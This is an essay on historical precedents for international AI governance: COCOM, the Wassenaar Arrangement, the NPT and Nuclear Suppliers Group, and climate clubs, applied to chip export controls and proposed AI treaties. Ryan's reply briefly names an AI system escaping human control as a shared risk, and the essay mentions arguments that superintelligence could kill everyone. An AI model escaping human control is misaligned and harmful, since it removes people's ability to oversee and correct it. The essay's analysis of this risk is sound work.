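# Nuclear, export-control and climate-club precedents in the debate over a club or a universal agreement on AI

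## The choice between a club and a universal agreement, and how to test a precedent

Governments that want to control a dangerous technology together can form a club or write a universal agreement. A club's members choose whom to admit and keep some of the benefits from outsiders. A universal agreement is open to any state, including rivals, that accepts its published terms. The choice is still open for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people on both sides of the debate draw on the same precedents: the export controls that the United States and its allies kept on the Soviet bloc, the treaty and supplier rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a club of countries that put a price on carbon.

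### The dispute of June 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for a club in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that has drawn many responses. He reasons that if AI soon amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it will probably be the main source of military and economic strength for any state that has it. A state three years behind the leader could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The same systems could also make repression easy and perhaps permanent. He therefore wants democracies to hold the lead jointly. Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, spread the economic gains and renounce AI-powered repression at home.

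Amodei wants the coalition to grow. It would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit less natural partners that are prepared to meet its standards. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both increase over time. Ideally, he writes, the entire world would eventually join. If some regimes stayed out, the democracies would at least be in the best position to contain them.

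On this view, excluding outsiders from goods, technology or market access is partly a way to reach agreement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the month before, argues that when American and Chinese developers are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to insist on it for fear of falling behind. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence in safety talks with Beijing. Anthropic has a commercial stake, since it competes with the Chinese developers that the controls would hold back.

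Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) replied within days. It welcomes Amodei's call for governments to have the power to block dangerous models but objects to the international half of the plan. A pathogen designed with a model's help, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition. A regime for such risks needs verification, meaning a way to check what states and companies do, and legitimacy, meaning that the states expected to obey its rules accept them as rightful. Ryan doubts that a coalition can easily get either. It could check its own members, where trust already exists, more easily than the places that worry it most. Many developing countries, with thin health systems and weak cyber defences, would bear the risks without having helped to write the rules. Democracies that claim authority from the consent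 of the governed would also weaken that claim by building a regime designed to exclude other countries.

Ryan's counter-example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the inspection system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which were designed for rivals as well as friends. For AI, Ryan would begin with a United Nations General Assembly process on verification and give a body with wider standing than any one coalition the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

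Ryan concedes that universal talks can fail. Negotiators spent a decade on a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing verification for AI early. But a better inspection scheme might not have kept the United States, a leading democracy, in the talks. Better verification may not be enough to secure an AI agreement now either. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at the London institute Chatham House judge that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both leading powers. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes and model weights, the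 numerical values that make up a trained model.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, an agreement would serve each rival's own interests. Each would still need some assurance that the other was complying, so the problem of verification remains.

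A club has its own problems, the first of which is deciding who belongs. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a reply to Amodei from September 2026, asks where the line around "democracies" would run and whether Türkiye and India would fall inside it. It favours regional blocs, which can tie AI rules to trade agreements. According to Chatham House, Pax Silica, an existing American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is explicitly based on shared interests in secure supply and economic advantage. It does not select members by regime type. Amadori, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects to the race itself, arguing that a coalition competing for the lead would still have to cut corners, so only worldwide limits on development would remove the danger.

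Amodei and Ryan both want rules that eventually apply to everyone, and much of their disagreement is about what should come first. Amodei would build a lead and then use it to draw others in, while Ryan would have outsiders help write the rules from the start. The most important question about the older regimes is therefore whether excluding states persuaded them to cooperate or led them to build their own supply.

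### The regimes that both sides cite

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a club in the strictest sense. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia used it to coordinate export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to sell listed goods or knowledge abroad. It withheld goods and technology of military value from the Soviet bloc and China, which had no route to membership. It had 17 members at its largest, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress (Casey, 2023).

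The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its members share a control list of conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each government decides for itself what to license. It does not target any named country, and Russia is a member.

Any state may join the NPT. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which use inspections and accounting to detect diversion of nuclear material. Nuclear-armed members have different duties. The treaty targets the spread of nuclear weapons rather than any particular country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) operates alongside the treaty. Its member governments agree on conditions for nuclear exports and withhold materials and technology from buyers that do not meet them. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the NSG during the Cold War.

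Nordhaus's climate club is a proposal that no group of states has adopted as he designed it. A country would join by adopting the common carbon price. Members would put a tariff on imports from every country that had not, so countries that decline to pay for cutting emissions would lose tariff-free access to members' markets.

These regimes are hard to divide into clubs and universal agreements. Casey separates "restricted" bodies such as COCOM, which confine membership to a select group, from "conditionally open" ones such as Wassenaar and the NSG, which any state may ask to join if it meets stated criteria. The second label slightly overstates their openness, because Wassenaar's members admit newcomers only by consensus, and Casey notes that politics has affected admissions across the conditionally open regimes. Wassenaar and the NSG are also clubs by the definition above, though their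 members include rivals. The climate club is mixed in a different way, since it would admit anyone willing to adopt the price and penalise everyone else. Who may join and what outsiders lose are separate decisions. Amodei's coalition would select its members and penalise outsiders severely, and a reader can accept either part of that design without the other.

### Why chips can be withheld

None of this applies to AI unless members control something that outsiders need. The candidate is compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Once a developer publishes a trained model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no government can recall them. Chips are easier to control because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the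 supply chain for the most advanced ones. China's own output is small by comparison. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) draws the same contrast between hardware, which policy can restrict, and software, which is harder to contain.

Many proposals treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to build a nuclear bomb. Proponents of the comparison admit that it has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and the release of a finished model's weights has no close nuclear parallel.

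Chips also reach places the regime does not control. The Lowy Institute's *US-China*, from November 2026, describes several routes. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in a scheme that allegedly sent about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. In October Malaysian customs officers seized servers holding about $12 million worth of AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Other Chinese users rent chips that stay abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such remote access, but by mid-November the Senate had not voted on it.

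Software can sometimes be controlled, because a developer that keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own servers can turn customers away. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June, just after Amodei's essay appeared, to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. Competitors can get around this control too, through what the industry calls distillation attacks, in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them.

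### What a precedent can and cannot show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the broadest survey of the nuclear comparison. It covers 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz ran keyword searches in two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

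Hatz's central finding is that these writers mostly use the nuclear comparison in three ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. First, it supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from trying to gain dominance. Second, it provides cautionary lessons. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to see an AI regime that locks in one country's advantage the same way. Third, it widens the range of policies that seem possible. Statesmen once seriously considered handing a decisive technology to an international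 body, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

A precedent can therefore be useful without being a template. If a nuclear policy worked because of some property that AI lacks, learning this tells governments what not to copy. But the way the review selected works biases its findings. A search for works that extract lessons from nuclear history will mostly return authors who think it has lessons to give, and Hatz excluded critics who rejected the analogy without studying a case. The review is good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence that they use it well.

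Hatz also reports two warnings from the historians among these authors: history offers no counterfactual, and each episode happened once. If a state under embargo fell behind in computing, that case alone cannot show whether the embargo or the state's own economic system held it back. Adding cases helps only somewhat, because COCOM, the NPT and the climate club differ in dozens of ways, and the climate club has no operating record, only a model. A case can show that something is possible, or reveal the steps that led to a result. An argument about AI has to rely on those steps, and testing them means checking four things.

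One test of a precedent is whom the regime excluded and whether **exclusion** changed their behaviour. How to judge the result depends on what the members wanted. Casey distinguishes controls that keep goods from a foreign buyer, controls that stop a country's own firms from supplying them, and controls that signal disapproval. Amodei's plan needs exclusion both to delay a rival now and to give it a reason to join later. Denial may slow a rival without changing what it wants, so evidence of delay is not evidence that exclusion gives a rival a reason to join. Denial can also backfire. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that chip controls could speed up China's independent production and so insulate it from later controls. In a disputed precedent from space technology, a 2007 US Defense Department report found that American export controls had encouraged other countries,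 many of them allies, to build competing industries.

One test of a precedent is what leaked from the regime and how. The remedy for smuggling is policing, and the remedy for sales by suppliers outside the regime is wider membership, but neither does much about copied know-how. How much leakage a regime can tolerate also depends on its purpose. A regime meant to keep a rival a few years behind can tolerate a small, steady flow of chips, but one meant to keep anyone from obtaining a model that could help build a biological weapon may fail if a single copy is stolen.

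The legitimacy of a precedent depends on who accepted its rules and why. A long list of members is weak evidence of legitimacy. States may comply because they think the rules are fair, because the rules serve their security, because somebody pays them, or because they fear the penalty, and these motives look alike from outside while the pressure lasts. Better evidence is what governments did when compliance became burdensome or the common threat faded.

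The test of fit is whether the feature that produced a precedent's result also exists in AI. Anyone who cites the precedent should be able to name that feature. IAEA inspectors can account for nuclear material because it is a physical substance that facilities hold in measurable amounts. If that is why safeguards work, the precedent may apply, with more effort, to chips in a data centre, but it does not apply to model weights that someone has already copied.

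## Denying technology to a rival: COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM is the older regime that most resembles the coalition Amodei wants. Supporters of a similar regime for chips cite it as proof that allies can cooperate to keep technology from a rival, while sceptics cite it to show how hard that cooperation was to sustain.

### How COCOM worked

By 1949 the British and French governments were worried about what their exporters might sell to the Soviet Union, which had just tested an atomic bomb. They drafted a list of goods to withhold and took it to their neighbours. American officials also wanted controls but thought the project would go better if Europeans led it. By January 1950, according to Casey, the United States and eight Western European states had agreed on lists and set up a committee of experts to maintain them.

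COCOM added items to its list or removed them only if every member agreed. Each government then wrote the agreed controls into its own law and ruled on its own exporters' licence applications. COCOM was based on an informal understanding, not a treaty, and had no formal way to punish a member that cheated. A government that wanted to allow a sale of the most sensitive goods had to ask the others for an exception, and any member could block it. The United States both requested and vetoed more exceptions than any other member, and its partners noticed this. Members also promised not to undercut one another by licensing a product for a country when another member had already refused to.

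The main benefit of this was that a government could more easily ask its companies to give up Soviet orders when it knew that companies in neighboring countries would not take them.

Secrecy also helped COCOM. The United States revealed the committee's existence only in 1953, after members of Congress complained that the allies were not doing their share, and the committee never published its lists. This secrecy let European governments avoid a fight with their own voters and deny involvement if Moscow threatened to retaliate. A coalition that openly claims to speak for democracies could hardly operate so secretly.

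COCOM's members never fully agreed on what the controls were for. The United States, which had little trade to lose, often wanted a total embargo that would slow the whole Soviet economy. Western European governments wanted a short list of goods with clear military uses. The Korean War led both sides to accept a broad embargo, but by the mid-1950s European pressure had shortened the lists. A shared fear of the Soviet Union had sustained the rules, and they had little legitimacy once it collapsed. Many allies then saw COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and the members closed it on 31 March 1994.

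### What changed in Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement kept COCOM's common list, its consensus rule and its reliance on national law, but dropped the parts that had restricted members' sales. A member may export a listed item as long as it notifies the others. If another member has refused the same sale, the exporting member need only consult that member first. The most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits, are on the list, but the arrangement doesn't require any member to withhold them from China.

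Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, and 42 now take part, according to *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, though Casey gives 48. China does not take part. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), Russia obstructed updates to the control list and used information exchanges to gather intelligence as its relations with the West worsened. When the United States and 37 other countries restricted exports to Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they had to coordinate outside Wassenaar.

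Russia could obstruct Wassenaar's control list because every member has a veto over changes to it, so its obstruction does not show that a regime cannot work with a rival inside it. A universal agreement on AI would run the same risk if it required unanimity to update its technical rules, but might avoid it if a majority or an expert body could make the updates. Wassenaar's founders also had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind and never meant it to restrain a great power.

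### The case for a new COCOM

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, and the analyst Emily Weinstein that a successor to COCOM was possible. They proposed "COCOM's daughter", a regime of "techno-democracies" that would control exports to Russia, China and other authoritarian states. They argue that the existing bodies are too slow, too compromised or too narrowly concerned with weapons proliferation, and that a new one could act faster and also deal with human rights abuses and economic competition.

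Casey gives a legal reason for such a regime. Many allies' laws let them control little beyond what an international body has listed. Japan could join the 2022 controls on Russia because they were internationally coordinated. The Netherlands was able to restrict chipmaking equipment partly because it could link the controls to human rights. A formal regime with its own lists would give such governments firmer authority to act.

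Without a coalition, suppliers may undercut each other. According to CSIS, when China launched a chipmaking programme called Project 909 in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it equipment while American regulators were still discussing US companies' export applications. CSIS wants a coalition that includes Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have important chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar.

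In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Galeev and Sastry call COCOM's results mixed even under nearly ideal conditions, though they also write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked." They advise modest expectations for chip controls. Their firmest conclusions are that suppliers must act together and that governments must be able to track goods after a sale, which COCOM often could not do. They favour a registry of where exported AI chips are.

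### Growing lists, leaks and quarrels

Lind and Mastanduno advise against reviving COCOM. They argue that growing control lists, leaks of restricted goods and disputes among allies weakened it and are already affecting the chip controls.

COCOM's lists grew partly because civilian technology also strengthens an army. In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued that the West should guard the know-how for designing and making products more closely than the products themselves. By that reasoning even office computers were a concern, because they would leave Soviet society better prepared to use advanced technology. American presidents also added items to punish Soviet conduct, and members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military. The chip controls have grown similarly. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and in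 December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI systems need.

Washington made many of these additions to stop leaks, which were COCOM's most persistent problem. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working abroad to steal technology. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in Western companies and set up dummy firms. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

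The most notorious leak came from companies in member states. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that COCOM restricted. The Norwegian paperwork listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork listed an older, unrestricted model. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, and Soviet submarines became much harder for NATO to track. Washington sanctioned the Norwegian supplier and banned imports of Toshiba products.

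Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that COCOM did not work very well. Each breach thus made the next easier to justify, and members began to lose the confidence in one another's compliance that had held the regime together.

It is hard to say how much the embargo achieved despite the leaks. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and he did not specify how much of the lead the controls produced. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6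 years a decade later. The two estimates may cover different technologies, but the later one puts the lead in the 1970s at at least twice Mountain's highest figure. Neither is precise enough to show what controls on chips would achieve.

The worst quarrel followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. Western European governments were working with Moscow on a gas pipeline that Washington opposed. The United States imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies as well as its own. European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and fulfil their Soviet contracts.

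### How far the Soviet comparison applies to China

Lind and Mastanduno's most important argument is that the Soviet Union made poor use of the technology that did get through. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they stopped to learn a new process. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say how many hands to use and how many times to turn it. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet organisations, including a truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Olympic Committee, outbidding one another for the same IBM computer. The Soviet Union might therefore have fallen behind even without an embargo, which weakens the claim that COCOM worked.

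Chinese companies absorb foreign technology well. China now supplies about 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. When SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy extreme ultraviolet machines, it bought more of the older deep ultraviolet machines and used them to make fairly advanced chips. A smaller share of these chips worked than at its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

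Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. They cite DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 rivalled American systems although the company had trained it on fewer and weaker chips. This shows that Chinese engineers can cope with scarcity, but not that they would have achieved less with more and better chips. Lind and Mastanduno also quote an estimate that a Chinese developer could need 3,000 or more of the chips then legal for export to match 1,000 of the restricted ones. Each chip denied to China may also do more harm than each machine denied to the Soviet Union did, because China makes good use of the chips it gets, while the Soviet Union wasted many of the machines it obtained.

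Supporters of chip controls reply that the chip supply chain has tighter chokepoints, stages of production that a few companies dominate. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and nearly every manufacturer of advanced chips relies on American technology, so an agreement among these three governments can cover a great deal.

Lind and Mastanduno accept that the technology is concentrated among allies, as it was in the Cold War, but think other conditions are worse now. Most allies fear China less than they feared the Soviet Union. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of COCOM countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Washington also negotiates with its partners one at a time. Chinese companies used the delay between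 the American controls and the allied ones to stockpile equipment.

Chokepoints work best before the target has had time to adapt. To use them, a few governments could agree to withhold a few machines. This policy is narrower than Wolf and Weinstein's because it does not need an institution that also handles human rights and supply chains. Lind and Mastanduno think a formal regime would force states such as South Korea to choose sides, and that some would refuse to join.

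### Chips, models and allies in late 2026

On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he added that no company could stop smuggling alone and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

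The scale of the smuggling is unknown. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the number of diverted chips the most important question of the hearings and says Huang did not answer it. McGuire, who supports tighter controls, focuses on a Singapore company called Megaspeed. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singaporean owner. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later acquired billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Huang says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. If it was, its method resembled that of the KGB, which also bought through dummy companies.

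The US Commerce Department has also restricted the renting of chips abroad, without waiting for the Senate. The rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that from 19 November exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American. The rule extends US controls again and gives those five countries a reason to resent them.

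China's own production has not made up for the shortage. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei's best chips are also less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than those figures might suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

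So small a gap is not enough to show that the controls failed. Nobody knows how large it would be if Chinese developers had been free to buy every chip they could afford. They might have drawn level. Benchmarks also compare individual models, so they do not measure how a shortage of chips limits how many copies a country can run or how many experiments its researchers can try. Developers can catch up through distillation, which chip controls do not prevent, or with smuggled chips, which would be a failure of enforcement, and the size of the gap does not show which happened. The gap does count against Anthropic's more ambitious hope of a 12-to-24-month lead, because the lead among models now available to the public is far smaller.

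Congress is close to tightening the controls again. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December. None of the three was law by 5 December, though McGuire thought Congress would probably pass them by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to allied companies and stop the Dutch manufacturer ASML from exporting any immersion deep ultraviolet machines to China.

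The allies object to the MATCH Act much as they objected to the pipeline sanctions. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing it, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The European Union's trade chief said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer coordination on equal terms. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023, so the dispute is mainly about who decides how far the controls go.

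### Signs that a denial regime is weakening

COCOM weakened long before it closed, and the number of exceptions was an early sign. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members requested thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners did too. The chip controls also have exceptions. The Biden administration gave TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to equip their factories in China, and Washington still allows some sales there of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell.

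Another sign is that governments begin to trade the controls for other things. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and chip-design software. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. An ally that has told its own companies to give up sales for security will find that harder to defend once Washington has traded away the same restrictions.

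The most lasting damage comes when foreign companies design American parts out of their products so that American rules no longer apply to them. American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, a loss that Lind and Mastanduno attribute to controls of this kind. Soon after the chip rules of October 2022, ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers could already find Japanese and European alternatives to some American chipmaking tools. If manufacturers switch, the United States will lose sales and much of its power to stop other countries from supplying China.

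## Joining an open treaty to a suppliers' group: the NPT and the NSG

The NPT depends on the agreement of the countries it restricts, unlike COCOM, whose members never sought the Soviet Union's agreement to the rules they imposed on it. Nearly every government that the NPT forbids to have nuclear weapons has joined it. Alongside the treaty, the exporters in the NSG refuse to sell nuclear goods to buyers that will not accept inspection. Several designs for governing AI copy this pairing of an open treaty with a suppliers' club.

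### What the treaty does and what the suppliers add

The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations on the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. States that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but may not help others get them. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and promises them technical help. The nuclear-armed members also commit to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

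In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for nuclear security, compares the early NPT to a white picket fence. France and China declined to join, as did several states with active weapons programmes. The treaty also left gaps in the rules on nuclear trade. Members had to insist on safeguards for the nuclear goods they exported, but not for the buyer's other nuclear facilities, and suppliers outside the treaty had no duties under it.

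In 1974 India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then began meeting in London to agree on common conditions of sale, and their group became the NSG. France took part even though it had rejected the treaty. The NSG's guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export law. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group began to require buyers without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. It also added rules for dual-use goods.

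The treaty thus provides the buyer's promise and a legal basis for inspection. Without it, exporters would be imposing conditions that few buyers had ever accepted. The suppliers' group keeps sellers from undercutting one another by offering weaker conditions.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. In an essay in Asterisk, Robichaud attributes this more to most governments' decisions not to build a bomb than to export controls. The knowledge spread quickly, and even fairly poor countries could have built one if they were determined enough. American and Soviet security guarantees made it easier for governments to go without nuclear weapons, sanctions and the threat of force discouraged them from building any, and a norm against acquiring them gradually took hold. If this is right, an AI regime that copied the export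 rules but didn't protect its members would lack much of what made the nuclear regime work.

### The cartel complaint and the exemption for India

Many developing countries object to how the NSG makes its rules. The NPT describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right", and governments in the Non-Aligned Movement have complained at successive treaty conferences that exporters' restrictions go beyond what they signed. Critics call the group a cartel, which is partly unfair because it does not fix prices or hold back supply to raise them. Its members do, however, set conditions that buyers must meet but have no vote on.

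The NSG became harder to defend in September 2008, when its members, urged by the United States, agreed by consensus to let India buy reactors and fuel for civilian use without putting all its facilities under safeguards. India had still not joined the treaty and had tested more weapons in 1998. It promised to separate its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

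Supporters said the deal would bring more of India's programme under inspection than decades of exclusion had. Critics replied that India would keep its nuclear weapons and still get the trade that other countries had renounced such weapons to obtain. The two claims are compatible. The exemption probably improved inspection in India, but it also showed other governments that a large enough country could stay outside the treaty and eventually get better terms. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not receive it.

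### Four designs for AI

The design closest to the NPT is "NPT+", which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. A few major powers, possibly including China, would keep the most advanced AI and agree among themselves on norms for using it. Other states would give up developing it in exchange for economic help and remote use of finished systems on terms the provider controls.

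This plan would demand less of inspectors than a ban on development, because it is easier to track goods crossing borders than to find out what a government does at home. A single cheat would also matter less, since a tenth nuclear-armed state would upset the balance of power much less than the first did. But the major powers would write the rules, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the plan could entrench a division between haves and have-nots. They also warn that major powers tend to excuse friendly states that break such rules. India had not broken the treaty, because it never joined, but its exemption shows the same favouritism.

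Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI and check that governments enforced them. Parties to the agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The proposal is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. A state found non-compliant would lose access to new chips until it met the standards.

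Any country could qualify in principle, but Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. China would then have to satisfy inspectors from a body in which it had no vote. That makes the agreement look more like an NSG with published entry conditions than like the NPT, which Moscow helped to write. Belfield answers that current export controls deny China advanced chips altogether, whereas this plan would give it a way to regain access. He also expects complaints from buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they lack the required regulation. Suppliers might be tempted to grant such valuable customers an exemption like India's.

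*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a plan that would give poorer countries more influence. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and together keep high-risk systems from non-members. They would negotiate safety standards through an international organisation and write them into national law. Countries due to receive benefits would help shape the whole package from the start, and could choose among subsidised access to models, computing capacity, help building their own expertise, and cash. Most states willing to accept the terms could join. Outsiders and expelled members would lose access to frontier chips and software.

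A generous plan has to deal with members that take the benefits and leave. North Korea joined the NPT, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that would not help a state that defected. Access to a model on someone else's servers meets that requirement because the provider can end it, but a stockpile of chips does not. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but argues that excluding China would seriously weaken the arrangement if China succeeds in building its own chip industry.

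*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the harshest terms for outsiders. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence and put every sizeable cluster of AI chips under international monitoring. Each party would have one vote in a general conference. A 15-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected from different regions, would decide most questions by majority. Majority voting would avoid the problem that Russia's veto caused in Wassenaar.

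Under the draft, parties could normally buy AI chips from one another. Sales to non-parties would carry a "presumption of denial", which is slightly weaker than a complete ban. Non-parties would also need the new agency's authorisation to buy any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Parties could use sabotage or military force as a last resort against a state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. Notes to the draft on If Anyone Builds It present the freedom to own chips without facing such action as a reason to join.

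A November 2025 version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, gives most members much less power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, replace the elected council with one made up initially of the United States and China. They argue that a smaller council could adapt the agreement more quickly and that the two countries could attract or pressure nearly everyone else. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would act by unanimous consensus, which brings back the veto by letting either government block a change. The two-country council makes a deal between the rivals easier to imagine, but it weakens the claim that other countries have consented to the rules.

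### What one defecting supplier could do

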